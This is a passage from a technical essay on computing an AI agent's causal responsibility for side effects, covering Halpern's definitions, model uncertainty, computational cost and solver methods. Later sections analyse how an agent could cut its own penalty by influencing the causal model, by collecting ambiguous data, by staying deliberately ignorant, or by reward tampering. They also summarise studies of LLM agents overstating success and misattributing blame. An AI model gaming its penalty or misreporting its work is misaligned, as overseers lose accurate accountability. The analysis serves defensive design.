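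Halpern proves that such changes can go on forever under the 2005 definition. There is an infinite sequence of models, each a conservative extension of the one before, and a context in which $A = 1$ is a cause of $B = 1$ in the odd-numbered models but not in the even-numbered ones. The 2015 definition limits these changes. An event that is a cause by itself remains one in every conservative extension, because whatever showed the dependence in the old model still shows it in the new one. But an event can still become a cause, as the robot's push did in the preempted version, and events can move in and out of larger causes, as the lock did.

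Halpern finds his result disconcerting but doesn't think it matters much in practice. A child who believes that throwing a rock is enough to shatter a bottle should change their causal judgments when they learn that the rock has to hit it. Most variables that nobody has noticed yet make a difference only in very abnormal circumstances, because otherwise somebody would have noticed them.

He turns this into a theorem for the 2005 definition combined with a ranking of worlds by normality. Suppose that the single event $X = x$ isn't a cause in $M$, and that $M'$ is a conservative extension whose ranking agrees with $M$'s about which settings of the old variables are at least as normal as the actual world. Suppose also that no world in which an added variable departs from its equation is at least as normal as the actual one. Then $X = x$ isn't a cause in $M'$ either. Under the same condition,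 whether several events together count as a cause can change from no to yes and back to no as variables are added, but never from yes to no and back to yes.

In the storeroom, the condition means that it must be abnormal for Ann or Bob to try the door. That may be true at night but not in a busy storeroom, where the lock can become a cause again. Halpern admits that the condition is strong. It can also undo the 2015 definition's verdict on the preempted vase, which relies on a world where $PH$ departs from its equation. If the ranking excludes such worlds, and care is normal in the storeroom, the smallest cause is again the two parties' carelessness together, so the person is part of the cause, as in the model without $RH$ and $PH$.

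Halpern and Hitchcock offer a more practical test. If adding more variables no longer changes the answer, that is a strong reason to accept the model. In the storeroom example, the answer stops changing once the model has a pair of variables for everyone who could plausibly have tried the door.

One could instead change the theory of causation so that the choice of variables matters less. Gallow's *A model-invariant theory of causation* (2021) proposes a theory whose verdicts stay the same when any inessential variable is removed from the model. On this theory, a cause passes deviant behaviour on to its effect. His manuscript *Causation, Production, and Dependence* makes the same proposal, starting from the idea that one event produces another if an unbroken process links them. Whether such a process exists depends on which inessential variables the model includes, so Gallow generalizes the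 idea to remove that dependence.

This would help with variables that merely add steps to a chain. But it covers only inessential variables, and the variables for whose push hits the vase are essential to the preempted case. A designer would also have to say what counts as deviant, which looks much like saying what is normal. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther call Gallow's theory perhaps the strongest competitor to their own, but argue that theirs matches people's causal judgments better. Beckers disputes some of their verdicts, so a designer can't yet rely on an agreed theory.

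### When the same probabilities fit different models

Even if everyone agrees on the variables, the equations may remain uncertain in a way that no experiment can resolve. Suppose the vase breaks with probability 0.5 whether the robot is careful or careless, and let $U$ be a chance factor that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. These equations both fit:

$$B = U \qquad \text{and} \qquad B = |U - R|.$$

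Under $B = U$, the chance factor alone determines whether the vase breaks. If the robot was careless and the vase broke, it would have broken anyway, so the carelessness made no difference. Under $B = |U - R|$, carelessness reverses which values of $U$ break the vase. If $R = 1$ and $B = 1$, then $U$ was 0, and a careful robot would have left the vase intact, so the carelessness was a but-for cause with degree of responsibility 1.

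If the designer ran a million trials with careful robots and a million with careless ones, about half the vases would break in each group under either model. Avoiding contingencies doesn't help, because uncertainty about which model is right affects the but-for test itself. This uncertainty also weakens the argument that a charge for differences averages out to the harm done. Under $B = |U - R|$, a careless robot breaks a vase that would have survived in half of the trials, and saves one that would have broken in the other half. If the designer charges for the vases it breaks without crediting the ones it saves, the average charge is half a vase, although carelessness doesn't raise the breakage rate.

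The uncertainty is sometimes smaller. Take the earlier hard and gentle pushes, which break the vase with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2. Given that a hard push has just broken a vase, the chance that a gentle push would also have broken it can be anything from 0 to 0.4, depending on the model. The chance that the hard push was a but-for cause is therefore at least 0.6 in every model that fits these probabilities. A designer who attributes 0.6 of a broken vase to the agent for each such break won't attribute too much on average. In the even case, the chance that the push was a but-for cause can be anything from 0 to 1, so there is no useful lower bound.

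*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) looks for a reasonable way to choose. With two actions and two outcomes, researchers often assume monotonicity, which means that if one action makes an outcome at least as likely on average as the other does, it produces that outcome on every occasion when the other would have. In the even case this assumption selects $B = U$, and for the hard push it gives exactly 0.6.

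Monotonicity doesn't cover cases with more than two outcomes. Oberst and Sontag give an example in which outcomes 1 to 4 have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 after the actual action, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 after an alternative. Outcome 2 occurs. One way of assigning random numbers to outcomes implies that the alternative would have led to outcome 3, and another implies outcome 4. Outcome 3 is a strange answer, because the alternative makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before.

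They rule out such answers with a condition called counterfactual stability. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$ after the actual action and $p'_i$ its probability after the alternative. If outcome $i$ occurred, the alternative could have led to a different outcome $j$ only if

$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i}.$$

In other words, switching actions must multiply the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than the probability of $i$. In the example, the factor is about 0.83 for outcome 3, 1 for outcome 2 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so the alternative action could have led only to outcome 2 or 4.

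The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. For each possible outcome $j$ it draws an independent random number $g_j = -\log(-\log u_j)$, where $u_j$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The outcome is whichever $j$ has the largest value of

$$\log p_j + g_j.$$

This reproduces the original probabilities. To find what would have happened otherwise, the modeller draws values of the $g_j$ that are consistent with what actually happened, keeps them fixed, replaces each $p_j$ with $p'_j$, and sees which outcome now comes first. Another outcome can overtake the actual one only if its probability has risen relative to the actual outcome's. In the example, the method gives about a 77% chance of outcome 2 again and a 23% chance of outcome 4. An action that changes no probabilities never changes the outcome, so in the even case no change is attributed to the robot.

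The case for this model is that it works with any set of discrete outcomes, excludes some implausible answers, and agrees with monotonicity when there are two actions and two outcomes. In 2019 Oberst and Sontag knew of no other model that satisfied stability and could represent every discrete distribution, though they hadn't shown that none exists. They say that data can't support this model over alternatives. The Triantafyllou team's results from the card game also depend on the model.

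How well the Gumbel-max assumption works depends on which causes the model leaves to chance. Suppose the robot puts the vase on the left or right shelf of a storeroom, and the person, without looking, knocks into one of the two shelves at random. The robot's choice always matters, because the vase breaks exactly when it is on the shelf the person hits. But the vase breaks half the time on either shelf, so a Gumbel-max model that leaves out the person's choice wrongly implies that the robot's choice never matters. If the model includes a variable for which shelf the person hits, its equations determine whether the vase breaks, and the Gumbel-max assumption isn't needed.

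### Agreeing on the model in advance

Halpern regards the dependence on a model as an advantage. Two people who accept the same definition of causation may still disagree about which model better describes the world, and he thinks that is the right thing to argue about, as lawyers already do. A designer can settle the model before the robot starts work, so that nobody can pick the variables after a breakage to suit their side, and everyone knows in advance which events will count against the robot.

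This answer works well for the storeroom. The model has only five variables and three equations, so the owner and the designer can debate them beforehand, and a camera can record the values. Agreeing on a model makes the charges consistent, which is much of what a training signal requires, though the model may still be wrong.

Having a program learn the model from data is a weaker answer. Oberst and Sontag tested their method on simulated patients with sepsis, using records of 1,000 patients whose treatment followed a nearly optimal policy. They hid the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes. They used the remaining data to learn a model of how patients respond to treatment, and used that model to learn a new treatment policy. Two standard ways of estimating the new policy's results suggested that it was better than the original, but it was much worse when they ran it in the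 simulator.

The model's counterfactuals were wrong too. For about 10% of the patients, it predicted that someone who had died would most likely have lived under the new policy. In one such case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick discharge because patients in the data usually went home when treatment stopped and their other vital signs were normal. A hospital that used this model to assign responsibility could blame the clinicians for a death because they continued a treatment that the patient probably needed. Everyone involved might have agreed to the model in advance, since it had passed the usual checks.

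Oberst and Sontag built their method to expose such mistakes. It picks out the patients for whom the model predicts a very different outcome, so a doctor can read their charts and notice the glucose levels. The designer of an impact penalty could check a sample of penalties in the same way before training on them. This check can reveal a missing variable if some other record contains it, but it can't establish whether $B = U$ or $B = |U - R|$ is the right equation.

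Agreement in advance would therefore have to cover the model's predictions and also which variables the program may use, how it fills in counterfactuals, and which trained version sets the charges, since retraining could change the charge for the same push. Relying on such an agreement also assumes that the robot has no influence over any of these choices. Freezing one version keeps the charges consistent, but only for causes that the model can represent. As Halpern notes, smoking can't count as a cause of anyone's lung cancer in a model with no variable for smoking. If someone later brings a dog into the storeroom, the frozen model will have no variable for it, and the robot may be charged for what the dog breaks.

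## What the computation costs

A designer who worries about the dog can add it to the model as a variable. Each extra variable lets the model represent more causes but increases the computation needed to calculate the charges.

The but-for test takes little computation because it needs only one recalculation. Turner's step-by-step comparison needs more runs, but only in proportion to the number of time steps. Halpern's 2015 definition takes more computation because the program also has to find the right variables to hold fixed.

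Suppose the model has $n$ two-valued variables besides the outcome. In each test, a variable changes its value as part of the candidate cause, keeps its actual value as part of the contingency, or follows its equation. *From Checking to Inference* (Ibrahim and Pretschner, 2020) sorts the variables in the same way. These three options give up to $3^n$ cases. The preempted vase example has four such variables, so there are 81 cases. With 12 variables there are 531,441, and with 20 there are about 3.5 billion.

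These counts assume that each variable has only one alternative value. With $m$ values per variable, the count is $(m+1)^n$, so 12 variables with ten values each give about 3.1 trillion cases. The earlier definitions also let the contingency change values, which raises the count for two-valued variables to $4^n$, or about 17 million for $n = 12$. Each case then needs a further check for sufficiency.

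If the designer only asks whether one action is a cause by itself, each other variable is either frozen or not, so 20 variables give $2^{19}$ cases, about half a million. But a designer who penalises the agent for parts of causes needs the larger search. A model of behaviour over time also has a separate variable for each action. If a robot and a person each act 100 times, there are 200 action variables, and the larger search has $3^{200}$ cases, a 96-digit number.

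### How hard the problems are

A cleverer method might avoid trying every case. Complexity theorists classify problems by how much such a method could help in the worst case, and call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a proof that a program can check quickly. Deciding whether the robot's push is a cause under the 2015 definition is in NP. Finding the right variables to freeze may be hard, but once they are known, a single recalculation confirms that the push is a cause. A problem is in the class co-NP if every "no" has a quickly checkable proof. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists think there is none.

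The second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains harder problems. Solving a problem in $\Sigma_2^P$ means deciding whether some choice works against every possible reply, such as whether a chess player has a move that keeps the queen safe whatever the opponent does next. Solving a problem in $\Pi_2^P$ means deciding whether every choice has a reply that defeats it.

Some problems combine two questions. To show that the largest group of mutual friends at a party has exactly five members, one must show that a group of five exists and that no group of six does. The class $D_1^P$ contains problems that combine an NP question with a co-NP question in this way, and $D_2^P$ contains those that combine a $\Sigma_2^P$ question with a $\Pi_2^P$ question.

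Degrees of responsibility and blame are numbers, so their complexity classes describe how a fast program could compute them if it could get instant answers to hard yes-or-no questions. In the table, $\mathrm{FP}^{A[\log n]}$ means the program asks roughly $\log n$ questions from class $A$ and can choose each one after seeing the previous answers. $\mathrm{FP}^{A}_{\parallel}$ means it asks all its questions at once. Each problem is complete for the class shown.

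| Definition | Variables | Deciding a cause | Degree of responsibility | Degree of blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Two-valued | NP | $\mathrm{FP}^{\mathrm{NP}[\log n]}$ | $\mathrm{FP}^{\mathrm{NP}}_{\parallel}$ |
| 2001 | Any | $\Sigma_2^P$ | $\mathrm{FP}^{\Sigma_2^P[\log n]}$ | $\mathrm{FP}^{\Sigma_2^P}_{\parallel}$ |
| 2005, single events | Two-valued or any | $\Sigma_2^P$ | $\mathrm{FP}^{\Sigma_2^P[\log n]}$ | $\mathrm{FP}^{\Sigma_2^P}_{\parallel}$ |
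| 2005, several events together | Two-valued or any | $D_2^P$ | $\mathrm{FP}^{D_2^P[\log n]}$ | $\mathrm{FP}^{D_2^P}_{\parallel}$ |
| 2015, single events | Two-valued or any | NP | – | – |
| 2015, several events together | Two-valued or any | $D_1^P$ | – | – |

Eiter and Lukasiewicz proved the results for causes under the 2001 definition in 2002. Chockler and Halpern added results for blame, and for responsibility when variables can have any number of values. Their earlier paper with Orna Kupferman covers responsibility for two-valued variables. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues proved the results for the 2005 definition in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014). Halpern's results for the 2015 definition cover only causes.

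### Where the difficulty comes from

Under the 2001 definition, a contingency must work no matter which other variables the modeller resets to their actual values. Finding one that works for every choice of resets is a problem in $\Sigma_2^P$. Eiter and Lukasiewicz showed that the check on resets is unnecessary when all variables have two values, so the problem drops to NP.

The 2005 definition also requires checking partial versions of the contingency, which keeps the problem in $\Sigma_2^P$ even for two-valued variables. Under this definition, a cause can consist of several events, so the program must also show that no smaller set of those events would suffice. That check is in $\Pi_2^P$, which puts the combined problem in $D_2^P$.

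The 2015 revision needs none of these checks, so finding a contingency is only an NP problem and ruling out smaller causes is only a co-NP problem. The change that removed several odd verdicts also made the definition easier to compute. Halpern's proof shows why computing it is still hard.

Suppose a master switch in the storeroom controls 50 lights, and an alarm sounds if the switch is on and the lights form a pattern that satisfies a logical rule. The robot leaves the switch off, so the lights are off and the alarm is silent. To test whether the robot's choice caused the silence, the modeller turns the switch on and may hold any of the lights off, while the rest come on. The robot's choice is a cause exactly when some pattern of lights satisfies the rule, and there are about a quadrillion patterns. Deciding whether any pattern satisfies a logical rule is the satisfiability problem, or SAT,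 the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

Once a program can answer such questions, computing a degree of responsibility takes little more work. The degree can only be 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, with the number of variables limiting how large the denominator can be. Chockler and Halpern's algorithm checks whether the degree is at least some middle value, discards half of the possibilities and repeats. With 20 variables, it needs about five questions. Computing blame requires repeating this search for every situation the agent thinks possible, so a robot that considers 1,000 situations needs about 5,000 questions.

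### Training is harder to afford than an audit

Suppose a computer can try a billion cases per second, which is generous because each case requires solving the equations again. With 20 variables, trying every case to find the causes of one change takes 3.5 seconds. An investigator explaining ten changes after an accident would wait 35 seconds, but a designer tracking ten changes at each of a million training steps would wait more than a year. With 12 variables, the same training run would take only an hour and a half, so computing exact charges might well be practical for a small model.

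An event can't cause an outcome that didn't happen, so the program can skip every change that did not occur. If each tracked change occurs on one step in a thousand, the wait of more than a year falls to about ten hours. This doesn't help a designer who bases the penalty on blame, because the robot incurs that penalty when it acts, whether or not anything breaks. The designer could also save time by computing the penalty for a random one in a hundred changes and multiplying it by 100. The average penalty would stay the same, but the robot's learning signal would be much noisier.

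If the model is small and fixed, the program can compute every verdict in advance. The storeroom has four contexts, so the designer needs only four verdicts and can look them up later.

Errors are also harder to catch when a robot learns from the program's output. An investigator can question a strange verdict and run the program again, but nobody reads ten million charges, so the robot learns from the wrong ones just as it does from the right ones.

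### Models with a simple shape

The results in the table describe the worst case, and most storerooms contain no alarm with a difficult logical rule. Ibrahim and Pretschner list several fields in which researchers compute causes quickly by restricting the problem. Methods for explaining database query results use a model with at most one equation. A method for explaining errors in hardware and software considers only single events and variables that do not depend on one another. Work on Boolean circuits, which combine two-valued inputs with "and" and "or", makes similar simplifications.

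The storeroom example shows why an equation with a simple structure helps. Suppose the equation for the vase contains only $\max$ and $\min$, each party's variable appears in it once, and everyone is careless. To find the robot's degree of responsibility under the original formula, the program computes the smallest number of other variables that must change before the breakage depends on the robot. It starts at $R$ and works outwards. At each $\max$ it reaches, all the other parts must be 0. If one of those parts is itself a $\max$, everything inside it must be 0, so the program adds up the changes needed. If it is a $\min$, a single 0 inside it is enough, so the program counts only the part that needs the fewest changes.

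For the person's two elbows, this gives the same degrees as before, 1/2 for $B = \max(R, \min(P_1, P_2))$ and 1/3 for $B = \max(R, P_1, P_2)$. The program reads the equation once instead of trying every combination. This works because no variable appears twice, so a change made for one part of the equation can't affect another.

The preempted vase doesn't have this shape because $RH$ appears in two equations. Whether the robot's push hits the vase affects both the vase and whether the person's push hits it. Leaving out $RH$ and $PH$ would make the model fit, but would again attribute the robot's breakage to the person. Ibrahim and Pretschner note that the database methods also drop the treatment of preemption. That may be harmless when explaining a query, but not when penalizing an agent for actual causes.

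### Using satisfiability solvers

Programs that solve satisfiability problems have improved so much that they often handle thousands of variables, despite the worst case. Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner (2019), in *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving*, translate the 2015 definition into a form that such a solver accepts. Their method takes a candidate cause and works for two-valued variables and models without loops. It changes the candidate's values, requires that the outcome not occur, and adds one condition for every other variable $V$:

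$$(V = F_V) \;\lor\; (V = v).$$

Here $F_V$ is the value the variable's equation gives and $v$ is its actual value. Each variable must either follow its equation or keep its actual value, so one formula covers every contingency. For the preempted vase, the solver looks for an assignment in which $R$ and $B$ are both 0. It finds one where $RH$ follows its equation and becomes 0 while $PH$ keeps its actual value of 0, so the robot's push is a cause.

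The method was fast on small models. In a test about the theft of a company's master key, with three suspects and 36 variables, the solver checked a candidate cause of three events in under a millisecond. Trying every case took more than five minutes or ran out of memory. At the solver's speed, ten million checks would take about two and a half hours.

However, the method can give wrong degrees of responsibility because it counts every variable that keeps its actual value as part of the contingency, even when freezing that variable is unnecessary. For the preempted vase, it reports both $P$ and $PH$, although freezing $PH$ is enough. A designer who used the size of this contingency in the newer formula would give the robot a degree of 1/3 instead of 1/2. Ibrahim and colleagues offer a version that finds the smallest contingency, but it has to go through every solution to the logical formula.

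Ibrahim and Pretschner instead have the solver find the best solution rather than any solution. One version finds the smallest cause within a list of candidates. They tested it on 224 questions about larger models, the largest with 8,207 variables. The older method answered 187 within the memory and two-hour limits, while the new one answered all 224, each within 100 seconds. For a model with 4,103 variables, it found causes in about two seconds. That is fast enough for an audit, but ten million such answers would take almost eight months.

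Another version doesn't need a candidate cause and searches for the cause with the highest degree of responsibility. It answered 63 of 67 questions. A model with 8,207 variables took 63 seconds, but a version of the key theft with 6,600 took 1,400 seconds, and one with 7,150 ran out of memory. Running time and memory use clearly depend on the model's shape as well as its size, so a designer can't predict them by counting variables. The designer also has to decide how much to penalize the agent when the solver fails to finish.

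This version returns only one cause, which is a problem when setting a penalty. In the joint version of the storeroom, the robot's carelessness and the person's are separate causes, each with degree 1. If the solver returns the person's, the robot receives no penalty for a vase it could have saved. Requiring the solver to include the robot's action doesn't fix this, because the solver could add that action to something that is already a cause without it. The designer would also need to check that every part of the cause is necessary.

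All these methods also assume two-valued variables. Representing a push that can be absent, gentle or hard takes at least two such variables and a rule that keeps the solver from using meaningless combinations of their values.

### Searching through possible actions

Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, look for good approximate answers within a fixed computational budget. They use the definition that accounts for what each agent knew, and they measure an agent's responsibility by its largest share of the actions in any cause and that cause's contingency combined. Their method allows variables with more than two values.

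The method builds a tree of possible changes to what the agents did. Each path picks a time step, an agent and a different action, and then either stops or adds another change. The program simulates what would have followed and records the changes if the outcome would have been different. It skips any set of changes that contains one it has already recorded. It chooses paths by Monte Carlo tree search, a technique common in programs that play board games, which searches more often in branches that have scored well so far. The score combines the agents' degrees of responsibility with a hint about the game, such as how close the losing team came to winning.

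The researchers tested this on Goofspiel, Euchre and Spades, with two agents playing against two opponents. For each game and hand size, they took 50 games that the agents did not win and ran each method ten times per game. They compared the tree search with random guessing and with two exhaustive searches, one through the ordinary game tree and one through their new tree.

With ten cards per player, the tree search always found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 simulated steps in Euchre and 350,000 in Spades. An exhaustive search of a single game could take more than 10 billion steps in Euchre and 6.2 billion in Spades. In 13-card Goofspiel, the tree search reached the target in 96% of runs, but the researchers could only compute lower bounds for the exact degrees.

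The comparison with billions of steps somewhat overstates the tree search's advantage, because an exhaustive search often finds the right answer long before it finishes and continues only to rule out a better one. The saving was much smaller, though still useful, when the researchers compared how many steps each method took to reach the right answer. The tree search needed at least 30% fewer steps than the exhaustive search of the new tree in four settings, and almost five times fewer in another. The tree search also provides no way to confirm that its answer is exact. The researchers could check only because they had already computed the exact degrees, which a designer who needs the method would not have done.

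Stopping the search early can make the robot's degree of responsibility too low or too high. It may be too low if the search misses a cause. It may be too high if the search finds that changing both the robot's action and the person's would have saved the vase, but stops before testing a change to the person's action alone. The robot may then get a degree of 1/2 for a breakage in which it played no part.

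The experiments also limited each cause and its contingency to four actions in total. Suppose ten careless parties each bump a shelf, and any one bump would have been enough. A search under that limit would find no cause, because the outcome changes only if all ten actions change. Each party would have a degree of 0 instead of 1/10. A penalty computed this way would miss the heavily overdetermined cases that led designers to look beyond the but-for test.

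The results were worse when the program didn't know the chance factors behind the game. In that case, it drew ten sets of chance factors consistent with what had happened and averaged the results. After 500,000 steps in total, both agents' degrees of responsibility were within 0.25 of the right values in more than 75% of runs. Triantafyllou and Radanovic found that more computation would not always remove the remaining error, because what happened in a game may not provide enough information about the chance factors behind it.

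Even when the chance factors are known, explaining one game of ten rounds takes hundreds of thousands of simulated steps, and explaining a million training games could take about 400 billion. The networks that Chuck and colleagues trained predict causes directly, without a search for each new event, but some of their predictions are wrong.

A designer could also use a language model to suggest which actions and contingencies to test. A wrong suggestion would do little harm, because one simulation is enough to show whether the outcome would have changed. But if none of the suggestions works, the robot may still have caused the outcome. To rule that out, the program would have to check every other contingency, which is why the problem takes so much computation.

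## Whether an agent can choose a model that shifts blame

All these methods start from a causal model that somebody has already chosen. If the robot can influence that choice, it can lower its penalty without being any more careful.

In the preempted vase example, suppose the penalty is 10 times the robot's degree of responsibility under the original formula. When the robot and the person are both careless, that degree is 1 in the detailed model, which has variables for whose push hits the vase, and 1/2 in the simpler model without them. Both models predict the same breakages, so we can't tell from data on breakages which is better. Switching to the simpler model cuts the robot's penalty from 10 to 5, although its push still breaks the vase. If the simpler model also treats the person's carelessness as an outside factor, the penalty falls to 0.

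The lower penalty can then change what the robot does. Suppose the robot sees that the person is about to be careless, and being careless itself would save the robot time worth 7. It will be careful if the penalty is 10 and careless if the penalty is 5.

### How the designer obtains the model

If designers write the causal model themselves, as Herlau did for his forest, the robot can reduce its penalty only by acting differently. The model may be too lenient, but training the robot won't make it more lenient.

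A program trained only to predict accurately could instead learn the model from data. The detailed and simpler models predict breakages equally well, and the penalty doesn't affect which one the program chooses. It may still choose the simpler one because that model has fewer variables. That mistake would favour the robot, but the penalty wouldn't have caused it, and other mistakes could count against the robot.

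The risk is much greater if the penalty helps to select the model. Suppose a program adjusts the causal model $M$ and the robot's policy together to minimise

$$\text{prediction error} + 10 \cdot \mathrm{dr}_M - \text{task reward},$$

where $\mathrm{dr}_M$ is the robot's degree of responsibility in $M$. The simpler model now beats the detailed one by 5. It would win even if it predicted somewhat worse, provided the extra error added less than 5. Nobody has to intend this. A designer could bring it about by training one large network on the whole sum, or by letting an agent write the causal analysis that sets its own penalty and then training it on the result.

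Beckers wants a definition of responsibility that AI systems can use in their own decisions, for example by trying to avoid becoming responsible for harmful outcomes. His definition relies partly on the agent's own beliefs, and for simplicity he assumes that all the causal models the agent considers have the same variables. The agent therefore can't mix the detailed and simpler models in one set of beliefs, but somebody has to choose the shared variables, and the agent could still favour equations that clear it of blame. The problem arises only if a designer trains the agent's beliefs on a penalty, which Beckers doesn't suggest.

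### Gathering data that clears the robot

A model trained only to predict can still be too lenient on the robot if the robot controls the data. Suppose that only the robot's bump is hard enough to break the vase, so the true equation is $B = R$. If the robot is careless exactly when the person is, then on every visit either both are careful and the vase survives, or both are careless and it breaks. Four equations fit these data perfectly.

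| Equation | Robot's degree when both are careless | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $B = R$ | 1 | 10 |
| $B = \min(R, P)$ | 1 | 10 |
| $B = \max(R, P)$ | 1/2 | 5 |
| $B = P$ | 0 | 0 |

If the program picks one of the four at random, the robot's average penalty is 6.25 instead of 10. A single visit on which only the robot was careless would rule out $B = P$ and $B = \min(R, P)$, and a visit on which only the person was careless would rule out $B = \max(R, P)$. The robot therefore gains by avoiding such visits if the program will use the data to set later penalties and the robot's training counts those penalties. The robot doesn't need to understand this, because a training process that compares policies over a long enough period could favour a policy that leaves the causes unclear.

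### Not looking

An agent can reduce its degree of blame in a similar way, because degree of blame is the agent's expected degree of responsibility across the causal models and contexts it thinks possible. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy thinks four situations equally likely before she throws her rock at the bottle. Her degrees of responsibility in them are 0, 1/2, 1 and 1, so her degree of blame is 5/8. If the modeller rules out an unexplained miss by Billy, one of the 1s becomes 1/2 and her degree of blame falls to 1/2. If the penalty is 10 times the degree of blame, ruling out the miss reduces her penalty by 1.25.

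Ignorance of the facts can benefit an agent more. Suppose the robot pushes a trolley through a doorway, and a person is standing behind the door on one trip in ten. Going fast saves time worth 2 but injures anyone who is there. The robot can look through a window first without losing anything. Its penalty is again 10 times its degree of blame.

If the robot knows how often people are there, it should look. Going fast without looking has a degree of blame of 0.1, so the robot gains $2 - 1 = 1$ per trip. If it looks and goes fast only when nobody is there, it gains $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$.

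Now suppose the robot believes that people are there on only one trip in a hundred. If it goes fast without looking, it injures someone on one trip in ten, but its blame penalty is only 0.1 per trip, so it gains 1.9. It would average only 1.8 if it looked, because people are in fact there on one trip in ten. A robot that learns by trial and error will therefore learn not to look. If it did look regularly, it would discover how common people are, and its penalty for going fast without looking would rise to 1.

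A robot that plans ahead using the same mistaken belief behaves a little better. It expects to gain $0.99 \times 2 = 1.98$ by looking, so it will look unless the penalty for looking exceeds 0.08. Deliberate ignorance thus benefits an agent mainly when its beliefs are already too favourable to it and checking would correct them. Judging the robot by what it ought to have believed removes this advantage.

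### Reward tampering

The closest theory to this problem concerns reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that determines its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with the information that function receives. If a causal model sets the robot's penalty, the model is part of the reward function, so replacing it with a more lenient one would be tampering with the reward function.

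A gridworld in which an agent should push diamonds into a goal area illustrates the problem. At the start, the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The agent can correct this by visiting a user, or it can step on two tiles that change the reward for each object. An agent that simply maximises the reward it receives makes both objects valuable and collects both.

Everitt and colleagues study such incentives with diagrams in which arrows show what can affect what. An agent can have an incentive to change something as a means to more reward only if a path of arrows leads from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Such a path does not guarantee an incentive. If designers write the causal model and the robot cannot change it, no path runs from the robot's actions through the model to the penalty. There is such a path if the program learns the model from data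 that the robot gathers.

The analogy isn't exact. Everitt and colleagues count a change in the reward function's information as tampering only if it goes beyond what the designers intended to allow. A robot that happens to turn its camera away before each collision might therefore not be tampering, although the learned model would still lack evidence of who hit the vase. And if the designers used the penalty to help select the model, a robot with a lenient model is doing what they trained it to do. The theory also doesn't predict how often real agents would find these opportunities.

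### How language models account for failures

Recent experiments with language models offer only indirect evidence. Some of those described here test whether agents describe shared outcomes in ways that favour themselves, but none let an agent choose the causal model used to determine its own penalty.

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents chose how much risk to take in a foraging game. The average of their choices determined the reward and the chance that a predator would catch them. After each round, each agent divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, but the gap was smaller than for people playing the same game (0.031 compared with 0.081). After a failure, agents that had taken more risk than their partners also accepted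 less extra blame for that risk than people did. All 800 agents used Llama-3.3-70B, and how they divided responsibility did not affect their rewards. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports a related tendency across 10 frontier models, which often rated an action more favourably when the prompt presented it as their own.

An agent that wrongly blames another company for a defect may not be trying to protect its own. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) simulated a six-step supply chain with an agent at each step and introduced a defect at one of the first five steps. In three-company chains using GPT-4.1 Mini, agents traced the defect correctly 13.4% of the time when it began in their own company and 44.3% when it began elsewhere. Arslan rejected self-protection as the explanation because accuracy still varied with the defect's position, from 5.4% to 97.7%, when a single company ran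 the whole chain. Matching positions gave similar results with three companies. An agent at the step where a defect enters sees it in the incoming material and naturally suspects an earlier step.

Agents don't always blame people, even when a person is partly at fault. In *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026), teams of agents voted on which part of their own system had failed. One system helped children with rehabilitation, and a parent was at least partly at fault in 50 trials for each of three language models. The teams blamed the parent in 0 and 5 of those trials with two of the models, and in 31 with the third. Asking each agent to assess its own conduct before voting raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on average, which would be surprising if self-assessments were mostly excuses. Sharing those assessments before the vote lowered accuracy, because agents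 tended to converge on the same wrong culprit. In a trading system, accuracy fell by 49 points for two of the models.

The evidence that agents overstate their success is stronger. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. In a separate set of 339 such claims, which users had challenged and agents had then admitted, 69.3% overstated how well the task had gone. These figures measure misreporting in general, and an agent that wrongly claims success may not be blaming anyone else.

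Misreporting also depends heavily on what the user asks for. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) showed six language models a tool failure that made the requested task impossible. The models claimed an unsupported success in 22.8% of responses. For the first three models tested, the rate was 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers and close to zero under neutral instructions. This looks more like giving users what they asked for than avoiding blame. Telling the models to be open about failures reduced the overall rate to 9.3%. Requiring separate entries for status, evidence, limitations and next action reduced it to 0.8%, although the paper didn't test whether this format also made models deny real successes.

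Even an honest mistake can shift blame if nobody checks it. In Arslan's main experiment, another language model acted as an auditor and tried to find the source of each defect. When none of the GPT-4.1 Mini agents had named the true source, the auditor found it in 4.1% of cases by reading the agents' reports and in 60.3% by reading the raw documents. Deleting only the line of the reports that named a suspected source raised the 4.1% to 45.2%. When an agent had named the right source, the same deletion lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. So if a designer lets an auditor set the penalty, the agents can influence it through their reports without changing any causal model. Giving the auditor the original records seems better than withholding the agents' conclusions, since some of those conclusions are correct.

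### Keeping the choice away from the agent

The simplest defence is for designers to write the causal model and store it where the robot can't change it. The model will eventually need updating, for example when someone brings a dog into the storeroom, and the robot may then try to influence the update. Everitt and colleagues describe agents that evaluate their plans using their current reward function. A robot built this way would use its current causal model to judge future breakages, so it would gain nothing by making the updated model more lenient.

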